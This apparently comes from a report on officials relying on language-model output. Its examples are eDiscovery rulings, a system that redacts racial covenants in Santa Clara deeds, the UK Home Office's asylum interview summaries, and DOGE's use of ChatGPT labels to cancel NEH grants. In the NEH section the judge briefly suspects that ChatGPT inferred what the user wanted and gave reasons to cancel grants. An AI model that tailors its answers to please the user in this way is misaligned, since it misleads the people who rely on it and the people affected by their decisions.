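Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests. The plaintiffs had not shown that any search string was deficient, and running the tool on everything would have meant processing several terabytes of data. LinkedIn had already disclosed that it was using TAR, as the existing order on electronic documents required. Courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", demands for information about how the other side searched, unless there is a specific sign that something is missing. The plaintiffs pointed to the size of the review population, but eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) reports that Beeler found this insufficient on its own.

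*Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (New York Law Journal, 2026) argues that the process around the tool, including sampling and validation, made LinkedIn's review defensible. But the plaintiffs and the court could assess only the plan for sampling, because LinkedIn did not have to disclose the results. Under the ruling, the plaintiffs must find other evidence of a gap before they can ask for an elusion estimate, which would be the most direct evidence that documents are missing. That other evidence could be, for example, an email to LinkedIn that another company produced and LinkedIn did not.

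*Cerebras*, decided in the same federal district a week later, had a different outcome because the two sides had negotiated the terms in advance. Each side must disclose the model and version it uses, any documents it excludes, all its prompts and its validation results. If it changes a prompt, it must show the other side the change within three business days. The practical lesson is the title of Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026). Courts can also insist on validation at the start of a case. EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* reports that in *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2025) the court criticised a proposed protocol for not covering validation.

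The prompt matters to the other side because it defines what the model treats as relevant, much as a codebook does for a researcher. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* lists prompts among the questions that *Schulte* left open. *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (Twigger, 2026) describes a later ruling about an expert witness whose team used AI prompts to pick the documents she read. The judge held that the other side was entitled to the prompts because they were part of the basis for her opinions, but her team had not kept a complete record of them.

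English practice is more cautious. In December 2025, the Competition Appeal Tribunal accepted AI-assisted review as a supplement to human review, subject to rigorous checks, but doubted whether language models could handle a case as complex as the one before it. Maria Shahid reports in the Law Gazette that a lack of guidance has held back adoption and that a working group is consulting on changes to the disclosure rules.

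### Racial covenants in Santa Clara County

Many older property deeds in the United States contain racial covenants, clauses that bar people of certain races from buying or living on the land. A 1940 deed in Santa Clara County, California, allowed people "not of the Caucasian Race" to live on the property only as servants. The Supreme Court made such clauses unenforceable in 1948 and the Fair Housing Act made them illegal in 1968, but they remain in the records because they pass with the land to each new owner.

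California used to rely on homeowners to request the removal of unlawful covenants, and Santa Clara County had received only a handful of requests. A 2021 law, AB 1466, requires all 58 counties to find and redact these covenants. Each county's lawyers must review every redaction, and the county must keep the original version. Santa Clara has 24 million property records, totaling 84 million pages. In a pilot in late 2022, two employees read 89,000 pages and found about 400 unlawful covenants.

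*AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that a Stanford and Princeton team built with the county's Clerk-Recorder. It searched 5.2 million pages of older deeds for racial covenants. Software converts each scanned page into text. A language model then decides whether the page contains a covenant and copies out the clause, and the software draws a box around the clause on the image.

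The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 80% of 3,801 pages that people had labelled, and tested it on 739 others.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Keyword search that allows misspellings | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5, given two examples | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 100% | 99.4% |

Keyword searches failed on bad scans, which turned "Caucasian" into "Causasan", and on words such as "white", which is also a surname and appears in street names. GPT-3.5 is old, and a current model might not need fine-tuning.

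Reading the collection at one minute per page would take about 86,700 hours. Surani and colleagues give this as 9.9 years for one person, which assumes work around the clock. Someone working 2,000 hours a year would need 43 years. The model finished in six days for $258 in computing costs, which excludes the cost of labelling the training pages and of the legal review.

### From the test to the whole collection

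About seven in ten test pages contained a covenant, compared with fewer than two in 1,000 in the full collection. The test included only about 200 pages without one. The model wrongly flagged none of them, but its actual false-alarm rate could still have been as high as about 1.5%, which would mean almost 80,000 false flags in 5.2 million pages. The county could therefore learn little from the perfect precision score about how many false flags its lawyers would have to read.

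When the team ran the model on the full collection, it made mistakes that had not appeared in the test, where the Santa Clara pages all dated from before 1940. Some deeds from the 1970s contain "fair housing" clauses that forbid discrimination by race, and the model flagged these as racial covenants because its training data contained no such language. More than 90% of the false positives from the later period had a confidence score below 75%, and no known real covenant scored that low. The team set the threshold at 75% and also removed clauses containing the words "fair housing".

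The researchers then checked a random sample of 200 of the remaining positive labels and found that two were false, for an estimated precision of 99% (95% confidence interval, 96.4% to 99.7%). Unlike the test score, this estimate comes from the pages the county would act on.

The system found about 7,500 deeds with racial covenants. Staff at the recorder's office review each result and send the deed, with the clause highlighted, to county counsel. Counsel can approve the redaction, ask for corrections or reject it, and the recorder changes the public record only after approval. Lawyers had confirmed more than 4,500 of the covenants when the paper appeared.

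### Why the deed labels are easier to check

A racial covenant is much easier to define than a relevant document. Most covenants name the excluded groups or limit the property to "Caucasian" people, so two lawyers would nearly always agree on whether a clause is one. Others are less explicit. In 1927 the Michigan Supreme Court accepted that a clause against buyers who would be "injurious to the locality" excluded Black people, although it did not mention race. A lawyer who saw such a clause could recognise it, but the model might not flag it. AB 1466 also covers discrimination on other grounds, such as religion and family status, which the team did not search for.

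A lawyer can check a deed label in moments because the evidence for it is a sentence on the page. A label such as "uncooperative parent" is harder to check because it depends on a whole report and on what the caseworker left out. Relevance labels fall somewhere in between, because a relevant email may look ordinary to someone who doesn't know the rest of the case.

Mistakes in deed review also do less harm and are easier to undo. A false flag takes up some of a lawyer's time. If counsel approves a redaction by mistake, the county still has the original. A missed covenant leaves an offensive clause in the record, but nobody can enforce it, and the homeowner can still ask the county to remove it. Some misses matter more than others because a single document can cover many homes. One covers all 196 homes in a Palo Alto neighbourhood, and 412 such documents account for nearly 19,000 lots.

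In both settings, a particular lawyer is responsible for the result, but the scope of that responsibility differs. Under Rule 26(g), the lawyer's signature covers the whole response, including the decision to leave documents out, which gives the lawyer a reason to sample the excluded documents. County counsel approves individual redactions and has no role in the pages the model did not flag. The statute also protects the county from liability for covenants it fails to find.

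The recall of 99.4% is weaker evidence about those unflagged pages than it appears, because many of the labelled pages came from searches for words such as "Negro" and "Mongolian", so the test may contain few covenants with unusual wording. A sample of 300 unflagged pages would be too small to settle the question, because even an elusion rate of 0.5% would mean 26,000 missed pages, more than three times the number of covenants found. To show that the system had found at least 90% of the covenants, the county would have to read about 19,000 random unflagged pages and find none. At a minute per page, this would take about 310 hours, less than 0.5% of the time needed to read everything. A quicker first step would be to run the model on the 89,000 pages from the pilot and count how many of the 400 covenants it finds, since the two employees did not rely on the model to choose what to read.

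## Summaries of asylum interviews at the UK Home Office

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a language model to summarise its interviews with claimants. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool assigns no labels, so nobody can calculate the tool's precision or recall. This report covers it alongside labelling systems because it is a well-documented case of officials who make decisions about people receiving model output based on case records.

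A caseworker has to decide whether a claimant has a "well-founded" fear of persecution, based on what the claimant said in the interview and what is known about the country they left. Interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and the Home Office's tool condenses each one into a short document. The Home Office has said publicly only that it uses "a Large Language Model". In *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, identifies the model as GPT-4o, which is now old. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about country policy documents.

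### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested the summaries in two eight-week phases, from May to June and from September to October 2024, at two of the units that decide claims. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), 60 caseworkers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, and each phase had a comparison group of 15 others. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

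Technical specialists, who check the quality of casework, read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They judged 9% of the summaries inaccurate or incomplete and removed them, and those cases went ahead in the usual way.

| What the pilot measured | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing a transcript | 23 minutes less (32%) | Caseworkers' own logs |
| Summaries removed | 9% | Specialists' reading of every summary |
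| Users not fully confident in the summaries | 23% | 26 survey replies |
| Users who found the amount of information right | 42% | The same survey |
| Users who would keep using the tool | 65% | The same survey |
| Quality of decisions | Similar with and without the tool | A sample of decisions, size not given |

The two time figures imply that caseworkers took about 72 minutes per transcript without a summary and 49 with one. The survey figures are much less certain. With 26 replies, 23% is six people, and the true share among users could be between about 11% and 42%. Only six people answered the survey after the second phase, so the Home Office left their answers out.

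The comparison of decision quality was too small to detect anything but a large effect. If reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases and found half the decisions sound, chance alone could have produced a gap of about 11 percentage points between the two groups, and the reviewers checked only a sample. The tool could therefore have moderately improved or worsened decision quality, despite the finding that it had no effect.

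The caseworkers in the pilot also never saw the 9% of summaries that the specialists had removed. In live use there is no sign that anyone reads each summary first, so caseworkers probably receive the faulty ones too. The pilot was therefore safer than the arrangement the Home Office later adopted. Its 23-minute figure also leaves out the specialists' time.

The evaluation reports most of its other limits. The pilots were small, the Home Office chose units that were available rather than representative, and all the methods relied on self-reports. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between the groups, but there were too few cases to test other characteristics properly. The evaluation recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring it closely in the early stages and evaluating it again after deployment.

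### What the checks found after the rollout

The summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026. Alex Norris, then the minister for border security and asylum, confirmed this the next day in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026). He had been asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. He listed the existing quality checks on interviews and decisions, described an inbox for reporting errors in the policy search tool, and said that the same approach for the summaries "is being set out". The Home Office had apparently not finished planning how to monitor the summary tool when it went live. A week earlier, in reply to a question about error rates, Norris had given the figures from the 2024 pilot.

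Most of what is known about the live tool comes from a six-month investigation by the Open Rights Group, which used freedom of information requests and questions asked on its behalf by two members of Parliament, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer. The replies, reported in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), show that Home Office specialists had checked 203 summaries since the rollout, of which 139 passed and 45 failed.

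Those two figures leave 19 summaries with no stated result. Neither Illingworth nor the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* explains what happened to them. Specialists may have flagged some of them without failing them, since both failed and flagged summaries went to a second review. But the second review covered 56 summaries, and 64 had not passed the first, so at least eight of those 64 did not get a second review.

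Of the 56 summaries in the second review, 30 failed again. If the 56 included all 45 original failures, the second reviewers overturned at least 15 of those failures. That would mean the specialists often disagreed about what counts as a failure, much as social workers and lawyers do when they label records.

The failure rate depends on which of these results count as failures. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, assuming the specialists chose the summaries at random.

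| What counts as a failure | Summaries | Share of 203 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed both reviews | 30 | 15% | 11–20% |
| Failed the first review | 45 | 22% | 17–28% |
| Did not pass the first review | 64 | 32% | 26–38% |

The Open Rights Group calls the sampling "dip sampling", but neither it nor Illingworth says how the specialists picked the summaries. The 22% figure is too high for the tool as a whole if they mostly picked cases that looked difficult, and too low if they picked short, simple interviews because these are quick to check. The confidence intervals cannot account for either bias.

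The Open Rights Group compares the 15% and 22% with the pilot's 9% and concludes that the live tool does significantly worse. The gap between 9% and 22% is too large to be chance. The gap between 9% and 15% is borderline statistically significant if the pilot produced about 350 summaries, a number the Home Office has not published. The two tests also used different standards, so any comparison is rough.

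### Which mistakes can fail a summary

The specialists score each summary on five criteria, but Illingworth reports that only two can make it fail, which are whether it is useful for getting oriented in the case and whether it is factually consistent. A factual consistency score of 2 or below is a failure. The specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score does not fail the summary.

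Suppose a claimant describes being arrested at a demonstration and later mentions, on page 38 of the transcript, that police went to her sister's house after she had fled. A summary that describes the arrest accurately but omits the visit contains no false statements and gives a caseworker a fair idea of the case, so it could pass. But the visit may be the best evidence that the police are still looking for her, which matters to whether she would be in danger if she returned.

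A specialist might decide that a summary with such a gap is not useful and fail it, but this depends on the specialist. In the pilot, missing information was itself a reason to remove a summary. The live test therefore seems more lenient towards omissions, and its failure rate might have been higher under the pilot's standard.

Omissions are also the mistakes that caseworkers are least likely to report, because someone who has read only the summary does not know what is missing. Illingworth found that the inbox for reporting bad summaries had received seven reports in four months, and sensibly treats this as evidence of how well the inbox works more than of how good the summaries are.

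### How many summaries nobody checked

The Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked about 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. It assumes about 70,000 summaries, based on the Home Office handling an average of 17,515 cases a month over those four months.

This number is probably too high. The tool started on 27 April, so the period was little more than three months, and a case the Home Office handles in a given month may not involve a new interview. John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that the total number of people waiting for a first decision had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025. If the tool had produced 20,000 summaries, the specialists would have checked 1% of them. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced.

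A random sample of 203 summaries estimates the failure rate with nearly the same precision whether it comes from 20,000 summaries or 70,000. The share checked matters more to the claimants whose summaries nobody checked. If 15% of 20,000 summaries failed, about 3,000 claimants would have had a summary that specialists would reject, and the specialists would have found about 30 of those summaries.

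### Reading everything in less time

The Home Office says the tool assists caseworkers, who make the decisions themselves. The tool produces no recommendation, and Norris told Parliament that it is "not possible for decision makers to use the tool to decide" a claim. Caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. The Home Office's routine quality checks also cover whether the caseworker considered every document submitted in support of the claim.

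The Home Office claims that the tool saves 23 minutes per transcript. Illingworth points out that these are minutes of reading the transcript, and concludes that the saving exists only "to the extent that the summary replaces the record". If caseworkers still read the whole transcript, it is hard to see how the tool would save that time.

A caseworker can save time without leaving any of the transcript unread. The Home Office designed the tool partly to help people get back into a case they already know, and users in the pilot said the summaries worked as a refresher. In Tuckett's survey of 252 caseworkers in summer 2025, 73% said they always or often used "interview-decide", in which the interviewer apparently goes on to decide the claim. A summary could spare these caseworkers, who have already heard the evidence, a second or third reading. Knowing the outline of a story can also help someone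 read the details faster.

The time saving could also have come from caseworkers skimming the transcript or skipping parts of it. The pilot could not rule this out, because caseworkers logged how long they spent but not what they read. They said in interviews that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence, because people in the experiments on reviewers often adopted a model's suggestions.

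Some caseworkers in the pilot said that they saved very little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. To check a sentence, they had to search dozens of pages for its source. This suggests that the people who checked the summaries most carefully saved the least time, and that some of the 23 minutes saved came from people who checked less.

The Home Office says it left out page references to keep the pilot technically simple and could reconsider this later. Page references would make it quicker to check what a summary contains, as the highlighted clauses do for lawyers in the California deed review. They would not reveal omissions, which a caseworker can find only by reading the transcript.

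Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, add that the Home Office does not require caseworkers to compare the summary with the transcript. A caseworker could therefore read every page, as the rules require, and still carry a mistake from the summary into the decision. The quality check that ministers cite does not address this, because it assesses whether the caseworker considered the documents and does not examine the summary.

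There is still a reasonable case for the tool, because caseworkers who read long transcripts unaided also overlook things. Tuckett's inspectors examined 102 case files and found poor recording and assessment of relevant facts, all in decisions from before the rollout. If an accurate summary helps a tired caseworker keep track of a complicated account, decisions could improve even if the summary is sometimes incomplete. A fair test would compare caseworkers with and without summaries, but the pilot was too small for this.

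### The pressure on caseworkers

How the Home Office manages caseworkers largely determines whether they use the saved time to think about the case or to finish more cases. Tuckett's inspectors did their fieldwork between June and December 2025, before the rollout, so their report describes the offices that later received the tool but does not assess the tool in use.

In the inspectors' survey, 84% of caseworkers said that senior managers prioritised quantity of work, and 2% said that they prioritised quality. About 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. The Home Office raised the productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main units was meeting its quality target. Caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year, typically after about 11 months. The Home Office had recruited more than 800 of them in 2023 without testing for the skills the job needs.

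The Home Office wants at least 75% of decisions to reach a satisfactory score in its own quality checks. Inspectors calculated that 54% did so in the year to October 2025, while the Home Office put the figure at 62%. By the inspectors' count, the checkers found serious weaknesses in another 40% but thought the outcome was probably right, and they thought the outcome was probably wrong in the remaining 6%. The pilot's finding of "no effect on quality" therefore means that decisions made with the tool were about as good as decisions that often fell short of the Home Office's own standard.

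A caseworker who is behind on a weekly target and has a 50-page transcript has a strong incentive to rely on a summary, because skimming the parts it does not mention saves time. The official who checks the decision later might not notice, since a decision letter can refer to the interview even if its author did not read all of it.

The inspectors also found that staff do not always follow the rules on AI. Only six of the 252 caseworkers surveyed had used the summary tool by then, but 38 had used AI tools other than the Home Office's two. The Home Office does not permit Microsoft's Copilot in asylum interviews or decisions, yet the inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in both. Managers said they had dealt with this misuse. The inspectors described AI use in asylum work as "in its infancy" and said the policy search tool's reliability varied.

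Senior caseworkers regularly check the technical specialists' work, and in the year to October 2025 they rated only 38% of the work on decisions as satisfactory. In the pilot, technical specialists decided which summaries were good enough to use, so their 9% figure is uncertain too, like the reference labels in the other cases.

### The legal opinion of March 2026

The Open Rights Group commissioned lawyers to assess both tools. Their opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, starts from the caseworker's duty to look at all the material facts. It argues that the tools, unlike an index or a search engine, write new text, which may "filter out" crucial information before the caseworker sees it. Johari (2026), writing for the Refugee Law Initiative, describes the same problem as a model reconstructing testimony. What the summary includes depends on the model's training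 and prompt as well as on what the claimant said.

The lawyers also object that the Home Office has not explained what it means by accuracy. The published 9% does not show whether the model invented facts, garbled them or left them out. Each kind of error would need a different remedy, and caseworkers would notice some more easily than others.

According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the opinion finds "a significant risk" that caseworkers who rely on summaries in place of the full evidence will overlook relevant considerations. A decision that ignores relevant evidence can be unlawful under ordinary public law, whether or not AI was used. But this argument applies only to caseworkers who rely on the summary in that way, and the Home Office can answer that its rules forbid it. The legal dispute and the 23-minute figure both depend on how much of the transcript caseworkers read when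 they have a summary, which is not known.

Other parts of the opinion do not depend on it. One is that the Home Office gave claimants no notice of the tool and no chance to correct its output. Another is that the Home Office had not followed the government's AI Playbook in important respects, or that there were serious concerns that it had not. The Playbook sets standards for departments that use AI. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office later confirmed that it had not followed the Playbook's principles. In its explanation, the Home Office referred to the pilots, but the Playbook came out in February 2025, before the full rollout of either tool.

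The opinion is legal advice to a campaigning organisation, not a court ruling. It was written from public information before the tool went live, and the Home Office might be able to answer some of its points with documents it has not published.

### What claimants are told

Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they cannot see the summary. The Home Office does not tell them that it has used AI. Norris said in April that the department gives claimants no details of its processes or tools and that this "has not changed" with the introduction of AI. Anna Turley, the next minister, confirmed the policy in August.

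The Home Office's reasoning for not telling claimants about AI is consistent, since it never told them about a caseworker's private notes either. But those notes come from someone who has read or heard the evidence, while a summary may be the first account of the interview that a caseworker reads. The Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* reports a legal opinion that not telling claimants is "likely to be unlawful" as a matter of procedural fairness. The opinion also identifies a possible breach of data protection law where claimants cannot correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data.

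Claimants are best placed to find omissions because they know what they said. A claimant who receives a refusal can see that it fails to mention, for example, a police visit to her sister, and can raise this on appeal. But she cannot tell whether the caseworker considered the visit and dismissed it or never read about it. If many refusals had such gaps, claimants and their lawyers would see each one separately and would have no reason to suspect the summaries.

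The Home Office has also refused to publish the prompt, which determines what the model treats as important. In the *Cerebras* lawsuit described earlier, the two companies had to show each other every prompt they used for document review. Neither the summary tool nor the policy search tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms. Illingworth quotes the Home Office as saying the records "are being completed retrospectively". In June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which rules on disputes about official information, let the Home Office withhold material about the pilots' evaluation. The ICO accepted in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the material concerned the formulation of policy and included information provided in confidence.

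This makes it difficult for outsiders to test whether the tool works equally well for everyone. The Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that summaries may be less accurate for people whose first language is not English. The Home Office says it has completed equality assessments for both tools, but Alsherif and Deen found that the department had not published them. With the prompt and some fictional transcripts, researchers could apply the method used on the London care records, changing the claimant's nationality or sex and comparing the resulting summaries.

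### Evaluation since the rollout

By October 2026 the Home Office had not published an evaluation of the live tool. In April, Norris said its analysts would carry out follow-up evaluations "in due course". The Open Rights Group found no plans for an independent audit. Illingworth reports the Home Office's explanation that the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". Caseworkers are already using the summaries in real decisions, so this is a poor reason to delay measurement, though it might justify delaying a final verdict on the tool. Testing of the policy search tool has stopped. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that Turley confirmed this in August, four months after Norris told Parliament that testing was continuing.

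The Open Rights Group used published data to try to measure the tool's effect on efficiency. It found that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. These figures do not show that the tool slowed anyone down, because the queue was already shorter, staff turnover was high, and the 23 minutes saved is a small part of the work on a claim. But they also do not support the idea that the summaries have sped up the system as a whole. The Home Office's evaluation said that a larger sample was needed to judge value for money.

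The Home Office could test fairly cheaply whether caseworkers still read the transcripts. Specialists could identify one important fact in the transcript of each of a set of closed cases that the summary leaves out. Caseworkers who had not seen the cases would then draft decisions, half of them with the summary and half without. If both groups mentioned the missing fact about equally often, the 23 minutes saved would come mostly from faster or less repetitive reading. If caseworkers with the summary mentioned it much less often, they would be saving time by not reading the transcripts, and the results would also give an estimate of how often important facts are missed as a result. With 200 drafts in each group, the test could reliably detect a fall from 80% to about 67% in the share of drafts that mention the fact.

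## ChatGPT labels and the cancelled US humanities grants

The Home Office has kept the prompt behind its asylum summaries secret. In the United States, a lawsuit over cancelled grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) made public a ChatGPT prompt, the labels ChatGPT returned and the sworn testimony of the officials who acted on them. The NEH is a federal agency that funds museums, universities, libraries and individual scholars. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. It had marked most of them as related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), often because ChatGPT had answered "Yes" when asked whether they were.

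Most of these administrative records concerned organisations rather than people, and a wrong label led to the loss of money rather than of a child or a right to asylum. But some grantees had made plans that depended on the money. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, says her grant required her to take leave from teaching, and the government cancelled it three months into the year it covered. Lee Jasperse of the University of Chicago lost a whole fellowship that depended on NEH funding.

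The judge who decided the case wrote the fullest account, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026). It draws on emails, spreadsheets and depositions, in which witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath before a trial.

### How two officials produced the labels

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable, but they did not cancel any.

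On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met the agency's leaders. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up in his executive office to cut spending. Both were in their twenties and had never worked in government, managed grants or reviewed humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "melting pot" and "gay", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The next day NEH sent the two men its staff's ratings. Fox then produced the final labels as follows:

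1. He took the short project description of each grant from the agency's spreadsheet.
2. He gave it to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt asked for a factual answer of under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and followed by a brief explanation.
3. He copied the answers into a spreadsheet, with the explanation in a column headed "DEI Rationale".
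4. He combined these answers with the staff ratings and sent the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman.

Fox gave ChatGPT no codebook or definition of DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how it interpreted the term. The words "at all" also set a very low threshold, since almost any project about people has some connection to diversity.

ChatGPT had only each grant's description, and Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the applications, the reviewers' comments or anything the projects had produced. NEH had awarded the grants after outside experts, its own staff and an advisory council assessed the full applications.

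According to McMahon, Fox used ChatGPT on the grants that staff had rated "not applicable". He simply marked as DEI all the grants that staff had flagged, according to the exhibit list published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the organisations that sued. ChatGPT could therefore only add to the grants marked as DEI. When its label differed from the staff's rating, its label was used, and nobody reread the grant to find out which was right.

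### Who read the answers

McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh checked whether ChatGPT's explanations made sense. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's answer.

Some answers should have looked wrong at a glance. One, about a history of the plastics industry, runs to nearly 180 characters and ends with the hashtag "#DEI". It also begins "This description", although the version of the prompt in the ACLS list prohibited that phrase. Fox may have used more than one version, or the model may have failed to follow the prompt.

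McDonald read some of the explanations without knowing that ChatGPT had written them. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where an explanation showed no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling the grant, but he acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected McDonald's recommendation. Participants in the experiments on reviewers often failed to notice a model's mistakes, whereas McDonald noticed some but could not persuade Fox and Cavanaugh, who had adopted them, to change their minds.

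Cavanaugh testified that DOGE generally tried to act fast so that government employees could not stall, and that he and Fox used "pressure tactics". On 31 March Fox told McDonald that pressure was coming "from the top", but Cavanaugh testified that the White House had applied none. If the two men had split the descriptions that Fox gave ChatGPT and spent three minutes on each, they could have read them all in under 30 hours per person.

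The cancellation letters did not mention ChatGPT or DEI. They cited the agency's priorities and the President's agenda in standard wording, so a grantee could not have disputed the label. When the plaintiffs sued, the government first produced 27 documents, none of which showed how the grants to cancel were chosen. After McMahon ordered it to complete the record, the government handed over about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT.

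### How many grants ChatGPT flagged

The claim that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 grants goes further than the evidence. The counts measure different things:

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox gave to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Cancelled grants that the government had marked as DEI |
| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's lists to cancel |
| 1,220 | Grants to organisations in the main batch of cancellations |
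| About 40 | Grants from the Biden years that survived |

The prompts fill rows 2 to 1163 of Fox's spreadsheet, so there are 1,162 grants, as ACLS also reports. The figure of 1,163 probably comes from the number of the last row.

McMahon does not say how many grants the 1,057 were drawn from. She describes them as identified "in this manner", but the final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings. If all 1,057 came from ChatGPT, it answered "Yes" for 91% of the descriptions. If, for example, 300 came from the staff's ratings, ChatGPT flagged 757, or 65%. Either rate is high for grants that the agency's staff had rated "not applicable".

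A "No" gave a grant little protection. About 420 of the grants on the lists to cancel had no DEI mark, and only about 40 grants survived, so an unmarked grant had roughly a nine in ten chance of cancellation. Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep, so a "Yes" meant the grant would be cancelled.

### Four labels and what went wrong

One grant supported an anthology of short fiction about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. ChatGPT labelled it DEI because it "explores Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust in the USSR". That description was correct, but the label was wrong because the prompt did not define DEI and so could not separate a book about a persecuted minority from a diversity programme. Fox defended similar labels in his deposition. He said a documentary about the 1873 Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed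 Black people in Louisiana, was DEI because it focused on "a singular race".

A whaling museum wanted to design an "inclusive, inquiry-based" exhibition around a whale skeleton. ChatGPT labelled it DEI because the aim of an inclusive experience was "aligned with DEI principles". The model treated the common word "inclusive" as a sign of DEI, much as the Michigan group's model interpreted "acid" as LSD. Giving ChatGPT a definition of DEI with a few examples would probably have prevented this.

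The history of the plastics industry describes how companies persuaded city governments to change their building and waste rules. ChatGPT's explanation summarises this accurately but gives no reason for the "Yes". McMahon suspected that the model had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants. That is possible, but ChatGPT answered "No" to some descriptions, and the wording "at all" may be enough to explain why it answered "Yes" so readily.

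One of those "No" answers concerned a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss literature about war. ChatGPT's stated reason was that the project focused on veterans. A discussion series about Chinese American veterans got a "Yes" on the grounds that it would recognise their contributions, and that explanation refers directly to their ethnicity. The two descriptions differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled test like the one on the Boston police narratives, where only race or sex changed.

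These examples cannot provide an error rate, because the plaintiffs' lawyers and the judge had reasons to pick the worst ones and nobody has labelled a random sample. Two careful readers would also have disagreed about many of the grants without a definition of DEI. If DOGE had written one, NEH's staff could have checked 100 random "Yes" answers in about five hours and estimated the share that were correct to within ten percentage points.

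### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs in *American Council of Learned Societies v. NEH* and in a second case brought by the Authors Guild and seven individual grantees. She held that the cancellations were unlawful on three grounds.

The first ground was lack of authority. Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, who must consult an advisory council, and gave DOGE no power over them. The government argued that DOGE only advised and that McDonald decided. McDonald testified that he was "the final decider", and the letters carried his name. According to ACLS's exhibit list, he and a colleague drew up a list of grants to keep, which suggests that NEH's leaders had some influence. But DOGE staff wrote and sent the letters and typed his signature, and McDonald could not explain why particular grants had survived. His email conceding that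 the decision was DOGE's was especially damaging.

The second ground was freedom of speech. The government may choose its own message, but McMahon held that NEH grants pay for the grantees' speech, and that the government cannot withdraw them because it dislikes the view a project expresses. The government relied on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let it fund family-planning projects while excluding abortion. McMahon answered that Congress had written that exclusion into law, whereas it had told NEH to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities. She accepted that a new administration may set different priorities for future grants, within the statute.

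McMahon also held that cancelling grants because they dated from the Biden years penalised political association. That holding seems more open to challenge, because an agency grant is weak evidence of the recipient's politics. The holding matters most for the roughly 420 grants not marked as DEI, although the ruling on DOGE's authority also covers them.

The third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by the government. Fox's search terms and ChatGPT's explanations singled out projects because they concerned Black, Jewish, Asian American or Indigenous people, or women. Courts demand a very strong justification for classifying by race or religion, and a strong one for classifying by sex. The government denied classifying by protected characteristics and argued that promoting merit and reducing waste were sufficient justification for the cancellations.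 McMahon found that nobody had compared the merit of any grants.

The government's denial is somewhat persuasive because the labels sorted projects by subject, and a white historian writing about the Colfax Massacre would have lost the grant too. McMahon treated sorting by a project's racial subject as a racial classification, and another court might examine that reasoning more closely.

### Responsibility for ChatGPT's answers

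The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. It said Fox used the tool only to bring out the context in a grant's description and to inform the rationale. The idea behind this is reasonable, since an official who consults a search engine or a reference book does not adopt everything in it, and a tool's output need not be the reason for a decision.

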